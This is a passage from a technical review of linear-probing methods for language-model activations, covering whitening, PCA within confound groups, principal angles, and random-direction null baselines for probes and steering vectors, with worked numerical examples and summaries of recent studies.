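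Whitening leads to the same direction as LDA. If one whitens the activations with W and uses the difference of means as the probe, that probe is W⁻¹δ in the original coordinates. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, prove that for two classes of equal size, after whitening with the total covariance T, the linear probe that minimizes squared error points along the difference of means. In the original coordinates this probe is T⁻¹δ, which has the same direction as W⁻¹δ.

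Luthra and colleagues also use a ratio, V, that helps in comparing directions. It is the sum of the two classes' variances along a direction, divided by the squared gap between their means. In terms of V, the AUROC formula from the first section becomes Φ(1/√V). In the first example, V is 0.74 for the difference of means, 0.50 after deleting length and 0.35 for LDA. Luthra and colleagues prove that, in whitened activations, V along the line between the class means can fall to zero while the classes still vary widely in other directions. Large within-class variance is therefore a concern only if δ overlaps with it.

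The LDA direction and the difference of means have different purposes, so a low cosine between them isn't evidence that either is wrong. The LDA direction is a filter, the set of weights that best reads the class from an activation. The difference of means is a pattern, the average difference in activations between the classes. Multiplying the filter by the covariance W gives back the pattern's direction. In the first example, W times (9, 2, 0) is (9, 18, 0), which is parallel to (2, 4, 0). If length differs between the classes, it belongs to the pattern even when the filter gives it little weight.

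### Concepts in high- and low-variance directions

Published examples show that concepts can lie in directions of high or low variance. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), difference-of-means probes lost almost no AUROC when they used only the first 64 principal components of the activations. Removing leading components from such a probe could take away much of what it detects.

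*Fresh in memory* (2025) gives an example of the opposite. It used a probe to distinguish data used in an earlier stage of a language model's fine-tuning from data used in a later one. The first two principal components explained less than 7 and 6 percent of the variance, respectively, and the two sets overlapped completely along them. Removing those components would hardly affect the probe, whether it tracked recency or a confound with equally low variance. Both studies ran PCA on pooled activations, so they show where the probe's information lies but not how much of it varies within each class.

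Whitening can also change conclusions about whether two concepts share a subspace. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) estimates a plane in activation space for each of two timers that run at the same time. After the within-class variation was whitened, the angle between the planes was as large as it is for unrelated subspaces. Before whitening, the planes were closely aligned along one direction, which carried 5.1 times the variance of a random one. Removing that direction increased the angle between the remaining directions from 54.8 to 78.3 degrees. But the removed direction also provided about 47 percent of the above-chance accuracy for one of the timers, so it was not just noise. A paper that reports such an angle should give it both with and without whitening.

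Li and colleagues instead ran PCA on the differences of means for their six states. This finds what the contrasts share, which need not vary much within any class. The shared component was weakest in Llama-4-Scout, but the probes were also weakest there, so a weaker shared component did not make the states easier to separate.

### Whitening and spurious correlations

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tested whether whitening helps a probe ignore confounds. Probe training usually penalizes the sum of squared weights. This favours directions with high variance, where a small weight is enough to change the score substantially. For the same effect on the score, a direction with variance 9 incurs one-ninth the penalty of a direction with variance 1. Whitening makes the penalty the same for every direction.

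Holstege and colleagues fitted logistic-regression probes to the final-layer activations of fine-tuned networks on three datasets. In one of them, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but the background usually predicts the answer. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird against a land background or a landbird against a water background. The team measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background and reported the lowest.

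Whitening raised this worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing. It also significantly improved results on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the confound is gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and the confound is the presence of a negation word. Whitening did move the MultiNLI probe towards lower-variance directions, so the likely reason for the null result is that negation was not a high-variance feature there, or that the task requires it.

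Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the high-variance features are the spurious ones. In the swapped example this assumption fails, and whitening would make the probe rely more on length.

Whitening also needs a good estimate of the covariance. When the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening magnifies the noise along them. In simulations with 1,000 examples, whitening with the raw sample covariance did poorly near 1,000 dimensions. Holstege and colleagues avoided this by using a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the variances before whitening.

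### Unregularized probes under intervention

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found that probes without a penalty can put most of their weight on directions that the network doesn't use. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. On a principal component with variance σ², the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (σ² + λ/n)

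where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, with λ = 0 for ordinary least squares. Even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it in a finite sample. Without a penalty, its weight is typically about s / (σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of the target.

With 8,000 examples and s = 1, this gives a weight of about 0.011 when σ is 1 and about 1.1 when σ is 0.01. Either component changes the score by only about 0.011 for a typical input. The low-variance component therefore has little effect on the predictions, but it can dominate the probe's direction.

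They trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict a person's birth year from the activation at the end of the name. For pairs of people, they then replaced the first person's component along the probe direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the second person's. As a reference, they also trained a direction specifically to succeed at this intervention.

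| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Penalized regression | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Trained on the intervention | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicted birth years best on its own training data, but intervening along it gave an error of 13.7, the same as not intervening. On an 80/20 split, its prediction error was 0.05 on the training data and 0.38 on new data, so a held-out test would have revealed the problem. Such a test would not have been enough in a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state process, where the least-squares probe predicted new data about ten times better than the penalized one but its direction still had almost no effect on the output.

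The top component of the Llama activations had a variance of 25,570, but the penalized probe gave it little weight, so variance alone did not determine the probe's direction. Such a component would affect a difference of means more. If its variance inside each class were that large, then with 100 texts per class, sampling noise alone would shift the estimated difference by about 23 units along it, compared with 0.3 along a direction whose variance is 3.83. Deleting that component could greatly improve the estimate, provided it doesn't contain the concept.

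Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty strength using the same intervention error they report, with no separate test set, so the penalized probe's reported error may be slightly too low. They tried only about a dozen penalties, so this is unlikely to explain the fall from 13.7 to 7.1. Their evidence from language models covers one model and one property. Their theory applies to regression on continuous targets, while most probes are classifiers.

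### Whether the two findings conflict

Holstege and colleagues recommend a step that shifts weight towards low-variance directions, while Emneby and colleagues warn against probes that rely on them. The findings are compatible because the two studies started with different kinds of probe. A penalized probe on raw activations can lean too heavily on high-variance directions, and whitening corrects that. Least squares has no such preference. When the covariance is invertible, whitening leaves its predictions unchanged, so it already behaves like a probe on fully whitened data. Its problem is noise, which both studies counter with some form of shrinkage.

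The two studies also measured different outcomes. Holstege and colleagues tested how well a probe classifies when the confound and the label disagree, while Emneby and colleagues tested interventions on the network. Neither study ran both tests, so neither shows whether the whitened probes that did well on Waterbirds point along directions that the network uses.

Sadeghi and Becker come closest to testing both uses together. They applied the family w(λ) to truthfulness and sentiment in three models, measuring how well each direction separates the classes and how strongly adding it to the activations steers the output. To compare steering, they chose strengths at which each direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Separation was best near λ = τ, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was strongest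 when λ was 10 to 316 times τ, which gives a direction closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the difference of means.

These results are also evidence against treating a low cosine as a warning in itself. The directions near λ = τ had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, far below the forum post's threshold, although that post deleted one component instead of shrinking them all. For truthfulness, switching to the direction that classifies better would have weakened steering in all three models. In Gemma, however, a large part of the difference of means neither separated the classes nor steered the model, and within-class PCA is meant to find parts of this kind.

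## Running PCA inside the groups of a confound

When a dataset mixes several languages, topics or formats, its activations may vary most between those groups. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025), the first two principal components of word vectors pooled over languages mostly separated English words from Japanese ones, and removing those components made the language clusters much less distinct. A researcher who took the first component of such data to represent a concept would have found a direction that separates the languages instead.

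Here we subtract the mean of each nuisance group, such as all the French texts, rather than the mean of each class of the concept, as in the previous section. This keeps the variation within each language, including variation in the concept. An axis that represents the concept throughout the data should appear within every language in which the concept varies.

### Two languages in two dimensions

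Suppose equal numbers of French and English texts have activations centred at (0, 5) and (0, −5). Within each language, the first coordinate represents sentiment and has variance 4, and the second has variance 1.

In the pooled data, the variance is still 4 along the first coordinate, but it is 1 + 25 = 26 along the second because each language mean lies 5 units from the overall mean. The first principal component is therefore the language axis, with 26/30, or 87 percent, of the variance. Subtracting each language's mean leaves variances of 4 and 1, so the first component becomes the sentiment axis, with 80 percent of the variance.

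That 80 percent is an average over the two languages, and one language could account for most of it. If sentiment had a variance of 7.5 in French and 0.5 in English, the average would still be 4, and PCA on the combined data would give the same result. But PCA on the English texts alone would give the other coordinate as the first component, with 67 percent of the variance. Combining the groups gives a more precise estimate of a shared axis, but checking that the axis is shared requires running PCA on each group separately.

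### Fitting in one group and scoring in another

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Split each group's texts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. In each group, subtract the group's own mean and run PCA on the training texts.
3. Compute the absolute cosine of the claimed axis with each group's leading components, and of the components of one group with those of another.
4. Take the axis found in one group and score the held-out texts of another, after subtracting the second group's mean. Record the share of variance along the axis and, if the texts have concept labels, the AUROC.
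5. Repeat step 4 with the groups exchanged.

Step 3 uses absolute cosines because a component's sign is arbitrary. The vectors v and −v account for the same variance, and software may return either. The sign matters in step 4. If positive texts score higher than negative ones in French, the researcher should keep that orientation for English, where an AUROC near 0 would mean that positive texts score lower.

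Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, show why step 4 needs the second group's own mean. They estimated a subspace for each of 88 languages in the model XLM-R, then projected one language's activations onto another's subspace and measured how much worse the model predicted missing words. Predictions became much worse when the projection used the mean of the language that supplied the subspace. When it used the mean of the language being tested, projecting in the middle layers hurt predictions only moderately more than projecting onto that language's own subspace did. Most of the apparent difference between the subspaces in those layers therefore came from the means.

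When a dataset of contrast pairs, such as a statement with "yes" and the same statement with "no", has no group labels, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) finds groups by clustering. The method averages the two activations in each pair, clusters the averages, and normalizes the activations inside each cluster. Averaging largely cancels the difference between the two members of a pair, so the clusters are less likely to follow the concept itself.

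### Principal angles

Matching components one by one fails when two groups vary in the same plane but their components point in different directions within it. Suppose the first two components are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in French, and (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 in English. Every cosine between a French and an English component is 0.71 in absolute value, although the two planes are identical.

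Principal angles compare the subspaces as wholes. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of A and B are the first k components of the two groups, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of AᵀB. In the example both cosines are 1, so both angles are zero.

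A common summary is the mean squared cosine:

overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / k

where ‖AᵀB‖² is the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and, as *Keep It CALM* (2026) notes, k/d on average for random ones in d dimensions. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) uses the same score to compare semantic domains. The average can hide a single shared axis, because two eight-dimensional subspaces with one axis in common and nothing else have an overlap of only 0.125. Papers should therefore give the individual angles too.

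An overlap far above k/d is easy to obtain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces from different domains in a space of 5,120 dimensions, where random subspaces would overlap by 0.0008. The persona subspaces for medicine and finance overlapped by 0.51, but the writing-style subspaces overlapped by 0.82 and the topic subspaces by 0.49, so the paper doesn't base its claim about personas on this overlap. The equivalent precaution for a sentiment axis is to compute the overlap for length and format as well.

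*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) fits an eight-dimensional subspace for the answers to questions separately in each language. It compares the overlap between languages with the overlap between random subspaces and, as a second baseline, between subspaces from independently trained models. Subspaces from another model have a realistic structure, but there is no reason to expect them to line up with the first model's axes.

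In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained separate subspaces in Llama-3.1-8B for sums of months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The overlap between tasks peaked in similar layers. They then took the part of the activation for "6 + 8" that lies in the combined subspace of the number and month tasks, and copied it into a question about months. The model tended to answer February, the month that 14 corresponds to. This is much better evidence of a shared representation than a small angle between subspaces.

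### Nearly equal variances and small groups

Sampling noise can rotate a component towards another one with a similar variance. Let e₁ and e₂ be the variances along two components. With n normally distributed activations, the rotation between them has a standard deviation of about

√(e₁e₂) / (√n · (e₁ − e₂)) radians

With variances of 4 and 1 and 100 texts, the formula gives 3.8 degrees. With variances of 1.1 and 1, it gives 60 degrees. The approximation doesn't hold for an angle that large, but the result means that the first component is practically arbitrary. With these variances, reducing the angle to 6 degrees would take 10,000 texts.

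The plane that the two components span can still be stable. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fit factor analysis, a relative of PCA, separately in thousands of regions of activation space. The ambiguity is exact there, because rotating the factors inside their subspace leaves the fitted covariance unchanged, so they treat the subspace as meaningful rather than any single axis. PCA picks out individual axes when their variances differ clearly. When they don't, it is better to compare the subspaces using principal angles, as long as the top k components don't include one of two components with similar variance and leave out the other.

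If a group is small, its leading principal axis may also reflect only sampling noise. Suppose the activations of 50 texts are pure noise, with a variance of 1 along each of 4,096 dimensions. PCA will find a direction along which these texts have a variance of about 101, because with so many dimensions and so few texts, some direction always fits the sample well. That direction will not recur in new texts.

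A real axis can also fail to recur across groups when there are too few texts. If the concept adds a variance of 20 along the same axis in two groups, random-matrix theory gives an expected cosine between the groups' first components of about 0.16 with 50 texts in each group and about 0.82 with 1,000, even though the true cosine is 1. A researcher should therefore compare the cosine between groups with the split-half agreement inside each group, using the same number of texts for every estimate. If that agreement is just as low, the low cosine between groups does not show whether they differ. Chang and colleagues had up to 262,000 token activations per language, but still warn that languages with small or noisy corpora probably gave less representative subspaces.

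### Cumulative residual variance

Principal angles weight every component equally, so a shared axis with most of the variance counts no more than one with almost none. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces cumulative residual variance (CRV), which accounts for the variance of each component.

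The CRV of Y with respect to X, written Y\X, measures how much of Y's variance remains as one projects out the components of X, starting with the largest. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of Y's variance remaining against the share of X's variance removed. This area is 1 if X and Y are orthogonal.

For example, let Y have 90 percent of its variance along axis 1 and 10 percent along axis 2, and let X have 80 percent along axis 1 and 20 percent along axis 3. Removing X's first component leaves 10 percent of Y, and removing its second has no effect on Y, so Y\X is 0.10. If X instead had 80 percent along axis 3 and 20 percent along axis 1, all of Y would remain for the first four fifths of the curve and 10 percent for the last fifth, so Y\X would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The principal angles are the same in both cases. CRV also depends on the order of the two datasets,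 since X\Y is 0.20 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

Mohamed and colleagues applied this to speech models by averaging the activations for each phone (speech sound) and each speaker, then running PCA on the averages. Phones and speakers occupied largely orthogonal subspaces in all six trained models. In an untrained network, the two leading phone directions lined up closely with the two leading speaker directions. Plain audio features had more aligned pairs of directions, but those pairs mattered less, and the untrained network correctly received a lower CRV score than the audio features.

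In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) extended the work to speech models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. They tested each model on all four languages and Thai, and added lexical tones to the analysis, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai. Phones, tones and speakers were largely orthogonal regardless of the training and test languages.

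The test languages differed most clearly in how much tone variance remained after Gubian and colleagues removed the phone directions. The most remained for Mandarin, less for Vietnamese and the least for Thai. Tones also depend least on neighbouring sounds in Mandarin and most in Thai, so the overlap between tone and phone directions in the models may reflect a correlation in the languages themselves. The researchers call this evidence far from conclusive. Three languages can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six.

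Both studies compared different kinds of information, for which a high CRV means good separation. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that CRV could also compare the activations of two speakers. The comparison would then be between nuisance groups, and a high value would be evidence against a claimed common axis, because the groups would vary along different directions. Y\Y, which compares a group with itself, gives the value to expect from identical groups.

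### Language as the concept and problems as the groups

Groups can also be small and numerous, each holding several versions of a single item. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) used mathematics problems translated into eleven languages to estimate a subspace for language. Each group is one problem in all its translations, because language is the concept and the problem is the nuisance.

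They compared two estimators, MEAN-SVD and their own DIFFPCA. MEAN-SVD averages the activations for each language and finds the main directions in which the averages differ. It can find at most ten directions, because eleven averages differ from their common mean in at most ten dimensions. DIFFPCA takes the activations for each problem's eleven translations, subtracts their mean from each, rescales the differences to equal length, and runs PCA on them. It can find more than ten directions because it also captures ways that translation affects some problems differently from others.

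Punglia and colleagues used two control subspaces with the same number of dimensions. One came from PCA on the activations, without using language labels or subtracting problem means, and the other was random. They fitted the subspaces on 7,500 competition problems and tested them on 250 school problems, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured capture, the share of the squared difference between two translations of a problem that lies inside the subspace.

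With ten dimensions, capture was lowest in the middle layers, at 24.0 to 44.8 percent for MEAN-SVD and 29.6 to 46.2 percent for DIFFPCA. Unlabelled PCA beat MEAN-SVD in two of the four models, with 26.5 percent against 24.0 in one and 34.6 against 32.8 in the other. Much of the capture therefore came from directions in which the activations vary strongly anyway. DIFFPCA beat unlabelled PCA in all four models, but this is partly expected, because DIFFPCA is fitted to nearly the same differences that are used to measure capture. With 100 dimensions, its capture on held-out competition problems rose from 47.9 to 74.0 percent in one model, while a random subspace of that size captured 2.8 percent.

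They then projected out each ten-dimensional subspace and tested a language classifier trained on unedited activations. Before the projection, its accuracy was 100 percent, and chance was about 9 percent.

| Model | MEAN-SVD | DIFFPCA | Unlabelled PCA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 44.1 | 36.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 100 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 100 |
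| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 100 |

Unlabelled PCA did at least as much damage as the language subspaces in two models, and almost as much in a third. With only the random control, the language subspaces would have looked specific. Classifiers retrained on the edited activations scored at least 99.7 percent in every test, so none of the subspaces held all the linear information about language.

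Editing the subspaces while Qwen2.5-7B answered questions gave a similarly mixed result. The edit that raised accuracy most, from 62.8 to 65.8 percent, also made the model switch out of the question's language more often. The share of answers that were correct and in the right language fell from 62.6 to 53.8 percent. Removing a single MEAN-SVD direction raised that share to 64.2 percent, but Punglia and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose this edit from 37, so the gain still needs to be confirmed on new questions.

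### Truth in affirmative and negated statements

Sometimes the leading axis differs between groups even though they share a direction for the concept. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found this for affirmative statements ("The city of Bhopal is in India") and negated ones ("The city of Bhopal is not in India"). A direction fitted to affirmative statements separated the true ones from the false ones but failed on negated statements.

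They modelled each activation as

x ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μᵢ is the mean of the statements with the same topic and form, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both forms, while the polarity-sensitive direction t_P reverses under negation. The axis of truth is therefore t_G + t_P in affirmative statements and t_G − t_P in negated ones. If t_G and t_P were perpendicular and equally long, these two axes would have a cosine of 0. Comparing the two groups' leading axes would then suggest that the model had no common truth direction, even though t_G would separate true from false statements in both groups.

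On topics left out of the fit, t_G gave AUROC values close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P gave values close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. An absolute cosine cannot show this reversal, because t_P lies along the same line in both groups.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a similar subspace without truth labels. Their method uses pairs of opposed statements, whose activations should cancel along the direction of the feature that distinguishes them. It takes the eigenvectors of CᵀC − XᵀX with the most negative eigenvalues, where the rows of X are the centred individual activations and the rows of C are the sums of the pairs. Along these directions, the sums vary much less than the individual activations.

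For each city, they wrote four statements, affirming or denying that it is in the correct country or an incorrect one, and added all four activations. In Llama-2, the first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements that named the correct country from those that named an incorrect one, regardless of negation. The third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. The second direction corresponds to t_P, because τp is +1 exactly when the country is correct. Bürger and colleagues had no third direction because they had already removed it by subtracting separate means for affirmative and negated statements.

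Schouten and Bloem's result shows that truth, which depends on the country and the negation together, has a clear direction of its own. They describe the three directions as orthogonal, but this is not a finding about the model, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be orthogonal. Finding no more than three directions is also expected, because four versions of a statement can differ from their average in at most three independent ways.

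The eigenvalues also help detect a contrast that mixes several features. If the pairs differ in a single feature, one eigenvalue should stand out. In COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, two did. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant, so keeping only that direction would have missed the second, which identified the sensible answer with 70 percent accuracy.

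### Recurring and missing components

A component that appears in every group may be a second confound or a property of the activation space. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) ran PCA separately on the word vectors of *War and Peace*, *Great Expectations*, *Ulysses* and *On the Origin of Species*. The first component was the same in all four books and reflected the geometry of the word vectors rather than anything about any one book. Chang and colleagues found that, within each language, spirals along the highest-variance directions encoded a word's position in the text. Text length could easily produce a recurring component in this way.

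*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) provides a useful test for such components. An earlier study had sorted sentences into two groups by their scores on a principal component of a model's hidden activations. The model could learn to predict the groups from examples in its prompt, and the study presented this as evidence that the model could monitor its own internal states. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the average of each sentence's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. These probes predicted the groups at least as well as the model did, so the model could have relied on the sentence's meaning or on a simple feature such as its length.

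A researcher can run the same probe inside each nuisance group to see whether a recurring component depends mainly on vocabulary. As with the text classifiers described earlier, a high score doesn't prove a confound, but the researcher should then check the component against length, topic and position before naming it after the concept.

Failing to find a component for the concept is also weak evidence against it. If the gap between the class means is Δ and a share p of a group's texts are positive, the gap contributes a variance of p(1 − p)Δ² to that group. This is 0.25Δ² in a balanced group, 0.09Δ² if 90 percent of the texts are positive, and zero if all of them are. The concept axis could therefore rank first among balanced English reviews and much lower among mostly favourable French ones, even with the same gap in both. Balancing the classes in each group removes this difference, but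 the concept may still vary less than topic or length. A low-ranking axis should therefore be scored on labelled texts from that group before anyone concludes that it doesn't apply there.

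## Comparing with random directions and testing behaviour

Suppose a sentiment direction still separates positive from negative reviews after a researcher has orthogonalized it against length and found it again within every language. The result needs a baseline, because arbitrary directions also separate classes, carry variance and change a model's output. Null directions, which are drawn at random under stated rules, provide that baseline. The rules matter because a direction can outperform one kind of null direction but not another.

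### Variance along a random direction

The variance of the activations along a unit vector u is uᵀTu, where T is their total covariance matrix. Averaged over all directions in d dimensions, this equals the total variance divided by d. A uniformly random direction in 4,096 dimensions therefore carries on average 1/4,096 of the variance, or 0.024 percent. A principal component that carries 20 percent of the variance has about 819 times as much.

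That ratio arises because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, regardless of what concept, if any, the component represents. A component that tracked text length could produce the same ratio. Having more variance than all 1,000 random directions would not show that the first principal component represents a concept either, because no direction can have more variance than it does.

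A covariance-matched null gives a fairer comparison than uniformly random directions. It draws each direction from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so the draws tend to lean towards high-variance directions. If one component has 20 percent of the variance and the other 4,095 dimensions share the rest equally, a covariance-matched direction carries about 3.2 percent of the variance on average. The component's share is then about 6 times the null average, compared with 819 times the average for uniformly random directions.

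*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compares the variance along a learned direction with the variance along 500 random ones. Across five sets of representations, the learned direction accounted for 1.63 to 4.82 percent of the variance, more than any of the random directions. The random averages ranged from 0.049 to 0.259 percent. These values equal 1/d for about 2,040 and 386 dimensions, so they mostly reflect the width of each model. In the paper's other, more informative control, removing a direction learned from shuffled labels left the probe's performance largely unchanged, while removing the real one made it collapse.

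### A ratio of 2,552

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) reports a much larger ratio for 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 language models. Henry estimated each direction as a difference of means from about 250 pairs of passages, removed it from the activations at a chosen layer, and measured how well the classes were still separated at the final layer. Separation is the distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes.

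Across 472 combinations of concept and model, removing the concept direction reduced separation by 66.3 percent on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07 percent. The median ratio of the first reduction to the second was about 2,552. This ratio was 377 in the first version of the paper, from May 2026. The August revision covers more concepts and models.

In the revision, Henry warns against reading the ratio as an effect size. In a model of width d, a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/d with any fixed direction, so removing a random direction has less effect in a wider model. Doubling a model's width roughly doubled its ratio. The ratio also depends on how one averages, since dividing 66.3 by 0.07 gives only about 950.

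The experiment does rule out that removing any single direction would have done similar damage. In all 472 combinations, removing the concept direction reduced separation more than removing any of the ten random directions, and that comparison doesn't depend on width. However, Henry had excluded 21 combinations, mostly in GPT-2 models, in which removing the concept direction did not reduce separation.

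A confound could also make a direction beat random ones. Subtracting the component along a difference of means closes the gap between the class means at the layer where the difference was estimated, whatever caused the gap. If the positive passages were longer, for example, a length direction would easily beat random directions. The directions for moral valence, causation and deception beat random ones even though human raters found that many of the negative passages for those concepts expressed the opposite of the concept instead of its absence.

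Beating random directions also doesn't show that the concept is confined to one direction. In Gemma-2-2b, a probe separated held-out passages with an AUROC of 0.948 before the removal and 0.95 after it. Henry has not yet tested whether removing any of the directions changes what a model writes.

### Null directions that resemble the real one

The main kinds of null direction differ in how much of the real direction's construction they keep.

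| Null | How to draw it | Explanation that beating it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Uniformly at random | Any direction would do |
| PCA subspace | A random combination of the leading principal components | Any high-variance direction would do |
| Covariance-matched | From a normal distribution with the activations' covariance | Any direction typical of the activations would do |
| Shuffled labels | Permute the labels and fit the direction again | The fitting procedure produces the result by itself |
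| Shuffled signs | Average the differences within pairs after flipping their signs at random | The paired differences produce the result without consistent labels |

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses covariance-matched and shuffled-label nulls together, since a direction could beat either one and fail against the other.

The choice of null has changed at least one conclusion. Earlier work found that replacing a GPT-2 activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it changed next-word predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction. This made the reconstruction errors look abnormal. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the comparison with covariance-matched random directions, whose effects were generally closer to those of the reconstructions, though how close varied by layer.

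Random directions drawn isotropically are a common control because they are easy to generate. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), such directions had cosines within about 0.02 of zero with the abstention direction, and steering along them caused no clear change in abstention, though this control used a single generation run. Some directions fail even this comparison. *CogBias* (2026) compared directions meant to reduce cognitive biases with 100 random directions of equal length and found no significant difference in any of eight combinations of direction and model. The bias reduction may therefore have come simply from disturbing the model, although a modest difference could have gone undetected with only 50 test samples for each kind of bias.

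A comparison with B random directions also cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). Lu compared eight effects with 100 random directions each, and all eight p-values were 0.010, the minimum, although the effects ranged from 0.138 to 0.761. It is therefore better to report the effect and the null distribution along with the p-value.

### SteerCheck and shuffled signs

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a direction for making Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with three kinds of null. They built this direction by averaging the differences in activation within pairs of examples. They then added it to the model's activations and measured the average shift in the model's preference between two answers across 128 test items.

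They scaled every direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, using KL divergence to measure how much the probability distributions differed. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so matching length alone could bias the comparison for or against the real direction.

The real direction shifted the preference by 4.23. The table compares this with 320 draws from each family.

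| Null family | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws above 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

After correction for three comparisons, the real direction had a significantly larger effect than the isotropic and PCA nulls at the planned 0.01 level, but the comparison with shuffled signs did not reach that level (p = 0.016). The four shuffled-sign directions with larger effects had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the real direction, so they were close to the same direction.

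One might expect random signs to cancel whatever the pairs have in common. They do shrink the common part of the average, but they shrink everything else at the same rate, and rescaling the result to a fixed length undoes the shrinkage. Luo and colleagues derive the approximation

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √(average of (dᵢ·u)² / average of ‖dᵢ‖²)

where dᵢ is the difference within pair i and u is the real direction at length one. If half the squared length of the differences lies along u, the standard deviation is about 0.71. Collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. In 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

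The p-value is still valid if swapping the two members of a pair would make no difference under the null hypothesis. But narrowly failing this test is weak evidence against the real direction when some of the null directions nearly coincide with it. The same problem may affect Noël's content-free directions, which also came from random sign flips. Noël scored them by the distance of AUROC from 0.5, so alignment with the published direction would raise their scores whether the cosine was positive or negative. Papers that use this null should report the cosines between the null directions and the real one, which can be computed without running the model again.

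Beating the isotropic null is weak evidence that an effect is specific to the real direction. Null directions with a cosine near 0 to the real direction produced 29 percent of its effect on average, those near 0.30 produced 73 percent, and those near 0.69 produced 91 percent. Many directions quite different from the real one would therefore also have beaten the isotropic null. These percentages combine the three null families and come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

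Luo and colleagues also required the direction to beat the nulls on the items where steering worked worst, and it failed against all three families of nulls. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so steering moved some answers the wrong way. The standard can be met, since a direction for continuing English text in French later passed a similar test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

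### Subspaces of equal size

Testing a claim about a subspace requires null subspaces with the same number of dimensions. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, made such a comparison for 30 personas that models adopted in long conversations. They tried to identify the persona behind an activation by finding the training activations with the highest cosine similarity to it. They did this in the full space, in a ten-dimensional PCA subspace, and in a ten-dimensional supervised subspace taken from the weights of a linear probe. The table gives AUROC, averaged over personas.

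| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, full space | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Nearest neighbours, PCA subspace | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Nearest neighbours, supervised subspace | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
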